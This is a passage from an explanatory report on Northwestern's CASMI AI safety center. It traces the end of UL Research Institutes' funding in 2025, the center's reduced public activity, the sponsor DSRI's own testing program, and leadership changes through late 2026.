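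The second-round projects were due to finish a month later, and the three-year commitment ended in February 2025. Neither partner appears to have announced a renewal or an end to the funding. CASMI's call for proposals is marked as closed, and there is no sign of a later one. Kindora still lists CASMI among the charity's active programs and reports that it accepts unsolicited applications, but CASMI's own page is more reliable.

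The center's public activity had narrowed even before the term ended. Until spring 2024, it regularly reported findings from funded projects on its news page. After May 2024, it posted almost nothing but Hammond's comments on AI news, his media interviews, and news of the award. The newest item on a July 2026 copy of the page is from December 2024. The researchers may have kept publishing through their own universities, but CASMI stopped reporting their work.

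CASMI's home page still names UL Research Institutes as its sponsor, but this is weak evidence that the funding continues, because university pages can stay out of date for years. In November 2024, for example, Northwestern Engineering's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* still called the sponsor the Digital Intelligence Safety Research Institute, a name it had dropped by September 2022. The charity's tax return for 2025 will be better evidence. If it lists no grant to Northwestern, the funding has almost certainly stopped. A listed grant would be less conclusive, because it could be for other research.

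#### A sponsor with its own program

DSRI now describes its work as independent AI safety assessment. It develops methods and open-source tools for testing chatbots, detecting AI-generated media and evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. None of CASMI's sixteen project titles mentions agents. DSRI's main page, UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety*, does not mention CASMI or Northwestern.

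Cramer had described a similar sequence around the time of the launch. In an interview for the *New Member Spotlight* of UIDP, an association of universities and companies, he said that when a research area is new to Underwriters Laboratories, "an effective approach is to fund a partner", and he gave CASMI as the example. He added that Underwriters Laboratories was building its own capacity and would do more research itself. This supports the explanation that the organization went to Northwestern because it had few AI researchers of its own.

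It also suggests an ordinary reason for CASMI's silence since 2024. If the center was partly a way for the sponsor to enter the field, it would need the center less once DSRI had its own staff and program. UL Research Institutes grew from 137 employees in 2022 to 218 in 2023, according to Cause IQ, though not as fast as Cramer had expected. He had predicted research spending would rise from $30 million a year to more than $250 million, but the charity's total expenses were $110.2 million in the latest filing summarized by Kindora.

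Brady was president of UL Research Institutes until November 2023, according to ProPublica's data, and Cramer then served as interim president for about a year and a half. James Hudgens, who had run the Georgia Tech Research Institute, took over on 23 June 2025 (UL Research Institutes, 2025).

On 2 November 2026, UL Research Institutes (2026) named Kevin Dixon executive director of DSRI, the post Crisman had taken in 2022. It described Dixon as a recognized leader in AI safety. UL Research Institutes' *Our Leadership* listed both Dixon and Crisman in December 2026 without giving titles, so Crisman seems to have stayed in another role. Cramer, who spoke for the sponsor when CASMI opened, was still on the executive team.
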